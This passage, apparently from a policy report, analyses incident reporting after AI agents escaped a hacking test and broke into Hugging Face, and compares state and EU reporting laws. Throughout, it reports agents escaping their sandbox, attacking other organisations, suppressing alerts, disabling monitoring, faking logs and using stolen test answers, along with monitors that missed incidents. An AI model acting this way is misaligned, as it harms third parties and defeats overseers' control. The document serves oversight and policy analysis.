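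However, OpenAI says in the same post that it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the current system includes those improvements, as seems likely, the estimate shows that the monitor can recognise this incident, but not how well it would recognise a different one.

Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but those that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The model kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to judge that nobody was being harmed. Monitors can also fail if agents interfere with them. OpenAI reported in October that some agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring,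 according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate alongside its estimate. The tests that began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 of them were behaving properly and a monitor wrongly raised a severe alert for 1%, staff would receive 200 false alerts. Investigating these would take 100 hours at half an hour each. At a rate of 0.1%, it would take ten hours, which a team could manage.

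The biggest problem with the estimate is that a page is only a warning, and OpenAI's staff had already received alerts 14 days and six days before the break-in. Both gave far more notice than the extra day or so that the new monitor would have added. The rule that staff must pause a test when they can't rule out a real problem might have prevented the break-in. Under that rule, the June alert might have been enough without a new monitor, although somebody would also have had to keep the test closed until they understood why the agents were misbehaving.

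A better test of the monitor would use incidents that were not used to improve it, and would also count false alarms on ordinary work. OpenAI could use the dozens of other cases it has reported to California's attorney general.

### What outsiders were allowed to examine

Nearly everything known about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI. However, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at its offices. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the unauthorised communication and about 700 had joined the attack.

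The investigators agreed to study the agents, not the company's response to them. OpenAI limited the study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in May and the alert of 19 July. It also excluded its own investigation process and planned remedies. Almost every record the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. So no independent investigator has examined why the test continued on 27 June or why it resumed on 7 July.

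Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI, who thinks the researchers did a good job but said almost nothing about OpenAI's organisational failures. METR had reasons to accept the limits. It took no payment, although it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, and it cannot force a company to open its records. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced how it edited the report. METR stands by its conclusions, which seem well supported, but they concern a different question from the one in this section.

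The arrangement resembles the American reporting scheme in which pilots describe their errors to a body that can't punish them. But pilots report their own decisions, while OpenAI admitted investigators on condition that they did not examine its decisions. An investigator with legal powers could have asked for the on-call notes from 27 June. California officials had no such investigation under way in July, and said the break-in did not meet the threshold of the state's AI reporting law.

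A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company that month.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment before the Hugging Face break-in, while assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that the attack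 was "entirely foreseeable", given what OpenAI knew about its models and testing environment.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and correct the behaviour, and pointed to its technical report, the independent report and its stronger safeguards. He said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

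OpenAI and the state agree on much of the chronology, but dispute whether people at OpenAI understood enough in May and June to be at fault for continuing. OpenAI says the significance of the warnings became clear only later, while the state says the danger was foreseeable. The threshold rule helps a little with this question, because a small chance of serious harm would have justified a pause even if staff did not foresee the attack on Hugging Face. But a court would judge the company by legal standards, and might not treat a poor decision by on-call staff as evidence of a reckless culture.

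Bonta also called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the figure comes from OpenAI, which told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were not all confirmed attacks on other organisations, and many may have been minor. The number alone also doesn't show that OpenAI is worse than its competitors, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more cases than one that does not.

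The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It wants a court to order monitoring and secure test environments, and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, but the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

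The lawsuit could make companies more or less willing to look for problems. It makes ignoring a warning riskier, which should make managers listen more carefully. But a state has now quoted a firm's own count of incidents against it, so a lawyer might advise other companies not to keep one. As in the nurse's case, the remedy is to aim penalties mainly at concealment and failure to act.

In September, outside researchers described about 17,000 posts that AI agents had left on a disused German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Outsiders found the evidence on a public website, much as online posts had alerted Beijing to the outbreak in Wuhan.

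### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI had announced similar ones. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day had identified three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July, after a weekend, and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

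The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. In August Anthropic found a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. A much wider search then covered about 481 million records. Automatic screening reduced them to 9.2 million, which a Claude model reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

These delays have a different cause from OpenAI's. As far as Anthropic's account shows, nobody there had noticed the intrusions, so there was no warning to escalate. The company had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records after the event. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet although the instructions told the models that the tests were offline. Anthropic acted on the day it first saw the evidence, whereas OpenAI took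 55 days. But OpenAI's public example had made the evidence much easier for Anthropic to interpret.

Irregular's work links several of the incidents. According to a Reuters report in The News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular when one of Meta's models broke into another organisation's systems. OpenAI described a further case in Irregular's test environment, after which the firm paused the tests and affected parties received a notice. A fault in one supplier's environment had exposed three competing companies, and any of them could have warned the others by reporting it early. Only Irregular was in a position to see all the cases, which made it something like an unplanned central body.

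Meta made its incident public on 5 August, after The Information, a technology news site, reported it earlier that day. This was one day after Meta launched its first coding agent, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The timing may be a coincidence. The press report suggests that the news reached the public faster through a journalist's sources than through the company's own process. On 7 August, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, questioning how well Meta detects unusual behaviour as it happens and how it decides to relax its safeguards for a test (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

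Google was not among the three companies that Osmonbekov counted in early August. Its published rules also work differently, because they depend on what a model is able to do. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on severe risks from its models, internal councils approve a response plan when tests show that a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. Google also aims to tell governments if such a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The warnings at OpenAI concerned what its agents were doing, so a similar rule might not have covered them.

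Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in acting before anyone investigates. When its new system detects that a model under test is trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. OpenAI's rule allows up to half an hour to notify somebody and, for a severe alert, another half hour to decide. Stopping first makes sense when a false alarm only interrupts a test run that the company can repeat, but it would be a poor rule for a product that customers rely on, where a wrongful stop might itself cause harm. Anthropic has asked outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a monitor that likewise ends the exercise and then flags it to a person.

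Publishing quickly also meant that Anthropic later had to correct its account. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with its models' behaviour, largely because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer study, the company concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that it should not have made such strong claims. Warning other companies in July was worth the correction, which Anthropic could have avoided by leaving the cause out of its first report.

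Anthropic also agreed to a broader outside investigation than OpenAI had. METR will have access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and either side can propose extending it. Until METR reports, it will be unclear whether it will judge the company's decisions as well as its models' behaviour.

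### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

The researchers believe that OpenAI's stated reasons for firing them were a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He said that talking to METR was his job, and he thinks the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that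 he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds that when Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told an executive about it.

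OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors. It declined to give details of the violations, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

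Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and neither can most of OpenAI's staff. Employees decide whether to raise a problem based on what they believe may happen to them. Suppose an engineer would give up 300 days' pay to avoid dismissal, and thinks discussing a problem with an outside evaluator carries a 1% chance of it. The expected cost is 3 days' pay. If the dismissals raise her estimate to 5%, the cost rises to 15 days' pay, and she may keep quiet about problems she would have mentioned in September. Her estimate could rise even if OpenAI's account is true, because she doesn't know what the three did and so can't be sure of avoiding it.

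According to the letter, former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* quotes OpenAI's reply that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". A company needs to stop staff from passing on secrets, and clear limits can make people more confident about what they may say. OpenAI could set such limits without discussing the three fired researchers, for example by listing what employees may share with an approved evaluator and whom to ask when in doubt.

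The dismissals might have little effect on reporting within the company, because an engineer who answers a page and pauses a test at night is following an instruction and has no contact with outsiders. But Korbak believes he lost his job for concerns he raised inside the company, and colleagues who believe him have reason to be careful about raising their own. Reporting to outsiders matters most when internal reporting has failed. If the team that saw the agents on the internet in May had found nobody inside the company willing to listen, an outside evaluator already working there would have been an obvious person to tell.

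No one has yet measured whether the dismissals made staff more reluctant to report incidents, and the strongest claims about it come from the people OpenAI dismissed. OpenAI could measure this because its monitors find incidents whether or not staff report them. That gives it an independent count, which federal inspectors had to build from hospital records. If staff also reported 40 of every 100 incidents the monitors found before October, but only 20 of every 100 similar incidents afterwards, the fall would be evidence that staff had become more reluctant. Staff might also report less because they expect the monitors to do it for them, so OpenAI would have to ask them too, preferably through someone who does not work under the managers who made the dismissals.

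## How quickly AI developers must report incidents to governments

OpenAI voluntarily told the public about the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. California already required AI developers to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, but officials there concluded that the law did not cover this one. New York and Illinois have passed laws that set a 72-hour deadline and take effect on 1 January 2027. All three states define a reportable incident the same way, so a developer that learned of a similar break-in in 2027 could still conclude that it did not have to report it.

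### Who must report, to whom and by when

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

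The office must review developers' reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. SB 53 doesn't authorise it to demand further details, inspect a company or order a test to stop. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that fails to report, but only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under SB 53 for failing to do so.

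New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. Without the second starting point, a company could delay the deadline by delaying its determination. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can share them with other government bodies and write rules requiring more information after an incident. Large developers must also register with the office and name three contacts for officials, which could save hours in an emergency.

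Illinois's law, SB 315, uses only the second starting point. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers have 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The report can be brief. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description. The reporting forms in all three states must also include a question about whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model.

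In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. A code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance sets specific deadlines. These start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start them.

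The code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The deadline may be shorter for a breach than for a death because a breach can still be spreading when the report arrives. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. None of the American offices has comparable powers under these laws.

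| Law | In force | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Determining that it occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027 | Having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
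| EU AI Act, with its code | Since August 2025 | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 to 15 days | AI Office |

New York and Illinois also have California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The three American laws define a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this causes death or injury
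- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

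The first three categories cover only incidents that have already caused harm. If thieves copied the weights of a model that could help design a weapon, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The 24-hour rule would not change this, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes that legislators made to an earlier, broader draft to satisfy opponents. They limited some categories of reportable incidents to cases of actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

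Reports of events that have not yet hurt anyone could give a government time to act, but only the fourth category covers any such events. Even without a report, a government would almost certainly learn that an AI system had killed 50 people. A narrow definition is still defensible, because injuries are easier to recognise than near misses, and Bommasani and colleagues had advised California to start with a short list.

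### The Hugging Face break-in under these laws

Nobody was killed or injured in the break-in, so only the fourth category could apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the law's coverage was unclear because the incident arguably met some of the conditions but did not clearly meet all of them.

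They thought the agents might have used deception, since the agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every means available, and in July outsiders did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The independent investigators later reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception. That evidence came out in late August, after the hearing and after any 15-day deadline counted from 20 July.

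SB 53's exclusion for tests covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI was testing the ability to hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion by describing the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena also thought the incident arguably fell outside the exclusion.

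The hardest condition to assess is whether the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the break-in caused little financial damage, and thought it a long way from an event that kills dozens of people. But it was an unsupervised cyberattack by agents that had escaped their developer's control, which is the kind of conduct the law lists. The law gives no baseline for judging the increase in risk. Suppose the break-in raised an expert's estimate of the probability of a billion-dollar AI attack in the coming year from 0.1% to 0.3%. The risk would have tripled but grown by only 0.2 percentage points, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that is material.

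Requiring an incident to meet all the conditions makes a report much less likely. Suppose the company's lawyer thinks there is a 70% chance that an incident meets the deception condition, 80% for the test condition and 30% for the risk condition. If the lawyer treats these as independent, the chance that it meets all three is about 17%, and the lawyer could honestly advise against reporting. Yet under the threshold rule for uncertain warnings, a 17% chance would easily justify filling in a form that takes an hour.

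Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that the law requires developers to know things before reporting that only an investigation could establish. It may take weeks to work out whether an agent was deceiving anyone or whether its conduct points to a larger danger, and the purpose of a report is to start that work. The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois helps only a little, because a company can report before it is sure of the facts but must still believe that the incident meets the whole definition.

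California's emergency office defended the threshold by saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for ordinary hacking, such as criminals stealing customer records, but the argument is weaker when the company's own model did the hacking.

Outsiders can't tell how many other incidents have fallen below the threshold, because companies report to the state, not the public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, and that no frontier company had met its reporting thresholds when the law passed. The emergency office must produce its first annual summary of anonymised, combined incidents by 1 January 2027. If the summary contains none, readers could wrongly conclude that nothing had happened, as officials in Beijing could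 have done from an empty database in December 2019.

### When a company "discovers" an incident

If the definition had covered everything OpenAI's agents were doing, the deadlines would have expired at the times shown in the table, depending on which event counted as the discovery. The agents were breaking into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July.

| Event that starts the clock | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
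|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team sees agents on the internet | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: staff trace a security alert to the test | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: responders find an intruder on a server | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI's evidence matches Hugging Face's | 23 July | 4 August |

With a 72-hour deadline, the state would have heard before the break-in if the deadline had been counted from any of the first three events. With a 15-day deadline, it would have heard in time only if the deadline had been counted from the first. Counted from 20 July, even the 72-hour deadline would have fallen after OpenAI's public announcement. As with outbreaks, the choice of starting point can matter more than the length of the deadline.

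SB 53 doesn't define "discovery". OpenAI's leaders could say that they discovered the incident on 20 July, while a prosecutor could point out that on-call staff had known part of it since June. Courts often treat what employees learn in their work as known to the company, but it is hard to predict how they would apply that principle here.

New York and Illinois base the test on what facts the company knows, which is stricter but leaves a similar question about whether to combine what different employees know. In the earlier calculation, a serious problem was unlikely given any one of OpenAI's three warnings, but more likely than not given all three. The clock could have started on 5 July if a court combined everything the company's employees knew, but might not have started until 20 July if it asked what any one person had reason to believe. The first reading would give companies a strong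 reason to bring scattered warnings together quickly, while the second would let them gain time by keeping the warnings apart.

### A short notice first, a full report later

Other industries avoid part of this problem by asking for two reports, a short early notice and a fuller account later:

- Nuclear plants in the United States, as described earlier, must phone the regulator within hours and send a written report within 60 days.
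- Aircraft operators in the United States must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident and file a written report within ten days.
- Under the EU's NIS2 directive, operators of essential services must send an early warning of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

The European code for AI models requires a company to send updates at least every four weeks after its initial report while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

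The American state laws require an initial report but no follow-up, though a developer may amend its report if it learns more. The initial report does not cover the questions that Arnold and Llerena think officials would need to ask, such as how the company detected the problem, how long it took to stop it and whether there were earlier signs. New York could require a follow-up report through its rule-making powers, while California would have to change its law.

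Splitting an incident report into a short notice and a full report matters because each can have its own threshold. Suppose a full report takes 100 hours of staff time, a notice takes two, and failing to report a serious incident does as much harm as losing 1,900 hours. By the threshold rule, a full report is worth writing when the chance of a serious incident is above 100 ÷ 2,000, or 5%. A notice is worth sending when the chance is above 2 ÷ 1,902, or about 0.1%. A single threshold for both would make companies either write many useless full reports or fail to send notices about warnings that deserved them.

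At 100 hours each, full reports on 80 incidents, about the number OpenAI disclosed to California, would take 8,000 hours. Filing 80 notices, then full reports on only the five most serious incidents, would take 660 hours.

A useful first notice would state what staff saw and when, whether it is still happening, who might be affected and whom to call. It would leave out the cause, because early explanations can be wrong. Anthropic had to correct the cause it gave in its first account of its own incidents.

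### The case against wider and faster duties

Companies object to the cost of reporting, and from January an American incident could require reports to four offices in three states. A developer that signed the European code might have to report to a fifth. Each extra recipient adds little work if the forms match, but companies' lawyers will want to check every form. The state laws partly address this. California and New York can let developers follow a federal rule instead if it is at least as strict, and Illinois's bill would direct its agency to allow this too. No such federal rule for frontier models exists yet.

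A more serious worry is that reporting could distract engineers from containing the incident. In the first hours, the engineers who understand the incident are also the ones who can stop it, and agents may still be loose while they talk to lawyers. Arnold and Llerena accept this point. They would relax the deadlines for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face break-in, and require only a simple notice where fast reporting would interfere with containment.

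They may concede too much on the break-in. While agents were attacking Hugging Face, the company needed to know who was responsible and how to stop the attack, and a two-line notice would have helped. The three state laws do not require developers to notify the victim, so a developer could report to an emergency office in Sacramento on time without telling the one organisation able to shut the attackers out. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to pass warnings to vulnerable companies, but requiring developers to notify victims directly would avoid relaying the warning through government. Someone other than the engineers could send the notice.

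Critics can also ask what a state office would do with a faster report. Arnold and Llerena themselves warn that information loses most of its value if it stays in an agency with limited authority. They expect the federal government to lead on national security, and find it confusing that some state laws restrict agencies from sharing what companies report about their internal use of models. California, for example, lets its office share incident reports and reports from staff, but gives no such permission for the summaries of internal risks that large developers submit every three months.

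The government offices that receive incident reports need strengthening, and there has been some progress. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office, which should help it hire experts. On 9 September California's governor signed two laws that create a framework for independent AI audits and a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Auditors won't speed up the response to a particular incident, but they may discover that a company doesn't follow its own escalation rules.

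Until the offices that receive incident reports improve, a shorter deadline mainly gets them reports sooner that nobody may be ready to act on. This is a good reason to build the offices' capacity first, but a poor reason to exclude near misses, because an office that never receives them cannot learn how to judge them.

The last objection is that companies may check less if they must disclose what they find. Under all three state laws, the reporting period starts when the company learns of an incident, so a company that reviews its records thoroughly will owe more reports than one that doesn't. If Anthropic had not searched its records in July, the reporting period for its incidents would not have started.

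Confidentiality is one remedy. The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but they don't stop an attorney general from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. This would suit a system for learning from incidents but not one for urgent notices, because officials need to know whom to call. Their other suggestion, setting minimum legal standards for monitoring and risk assessment, is more promising because it would prevent a company from avoiding its duty to report by choosing not to look for incidents.

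### Legal protection for staff who report

Employees may also report problems that their company does not. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true, so a mistaken report made on good grounds is still protected.

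Employees who sue need only show that reporting was probably a contributing factor in, for example, their dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, which matters because a verdict years later does little to reassure a colleague deciding now whether to speak up.

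But the special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across the agents' messages would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Late amendments also removed contractors, according to the committee. Outside firms build some of the environments in which companies test their models, so contractors may be the first to notice a leak. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late narrowing of eligibility.

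SB 53's protection also depends on who receives the report. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. It omits independent evaluators such as METR and the emergency office that receives the company's own incident reports. One of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. This part of SB 53 would probably not have protected those conversations. A version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the governor signed it adds the state's emergency agency to the list, but leaves out California's burden of proof, which favours employees. New York's RAISE Act has no section on staff, so they would depend on the state's general labour law.

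SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous employee reports. They must give the employee who filed a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. That schedule may keep a complaint from being forgotten, but it is much too slow for an urgent warning. A warning filed just after a quarterly review could take three months to reach the board, unless someone below board level acts on it first.

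### Attempts to change the rules

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until the governor signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under the proposal, the law would cover models still in training or evaluation, and developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks 18 days before OpenAI's request.

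The duty to monitor is the most useful part because it would make it harder for a company to avoid reporting by not looking for incidents. The proposed definition would also cover the Hugging Face break-in without any argument about deception or catastrophe. However, it might not have covered the earlier warnings, because in late June and early July the agents were getting past OpenAI's own security, and the outage involved OpenAI's own server. Unless officials read "could" broadly, the company would still not have had to report anything until it knew its agents had attacked somebody else.

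Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI welcomed the specific request but found the company's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny". A Business Insider journalist suggested that OpenAI benefits from advertising how good its unreleased models are at hacking. These doubts don't make the proposal worse, but they are reasons to read its eventual wording closely.

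OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes new laws on subjects such as children's safety, data brokers and automated dismissal decisions, but mentions no change to SB 53's incident reporting.

California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates each year, starting by January 2027, to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, although a spokesperson for the governor told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". New York's office may be able to act sooner because it can consider additional reporting requirements without a new law. However, a developer might challenge a rule that went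 well beyond the statute.

Congress has considered several bills but has passed none that sets a general reporting duty for frontier developers. A House bill proposed in June would require them to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that one of those 11 bills included incident reporting and outside audits, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

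A narrower Senate bill, S. 5601, would apply only to AI companies that hold or are seeking at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts. They would have 72 hours to notify the Defense Department of anything that poses an acute national security risk, and the department would then have seven days to inform Congress, according to Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The state laws, by contrast, set no deadline for the recipient to pass a report on. The bill would also cover known or suspected theft of a model, even if nobody was hurt.

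The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a divided government. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster than Congress. If states copy the existing definition of a reportable incident along with the shorter deadline, more offices will be set up to receive reports, but developers still won't have to report incidents outside that definition.
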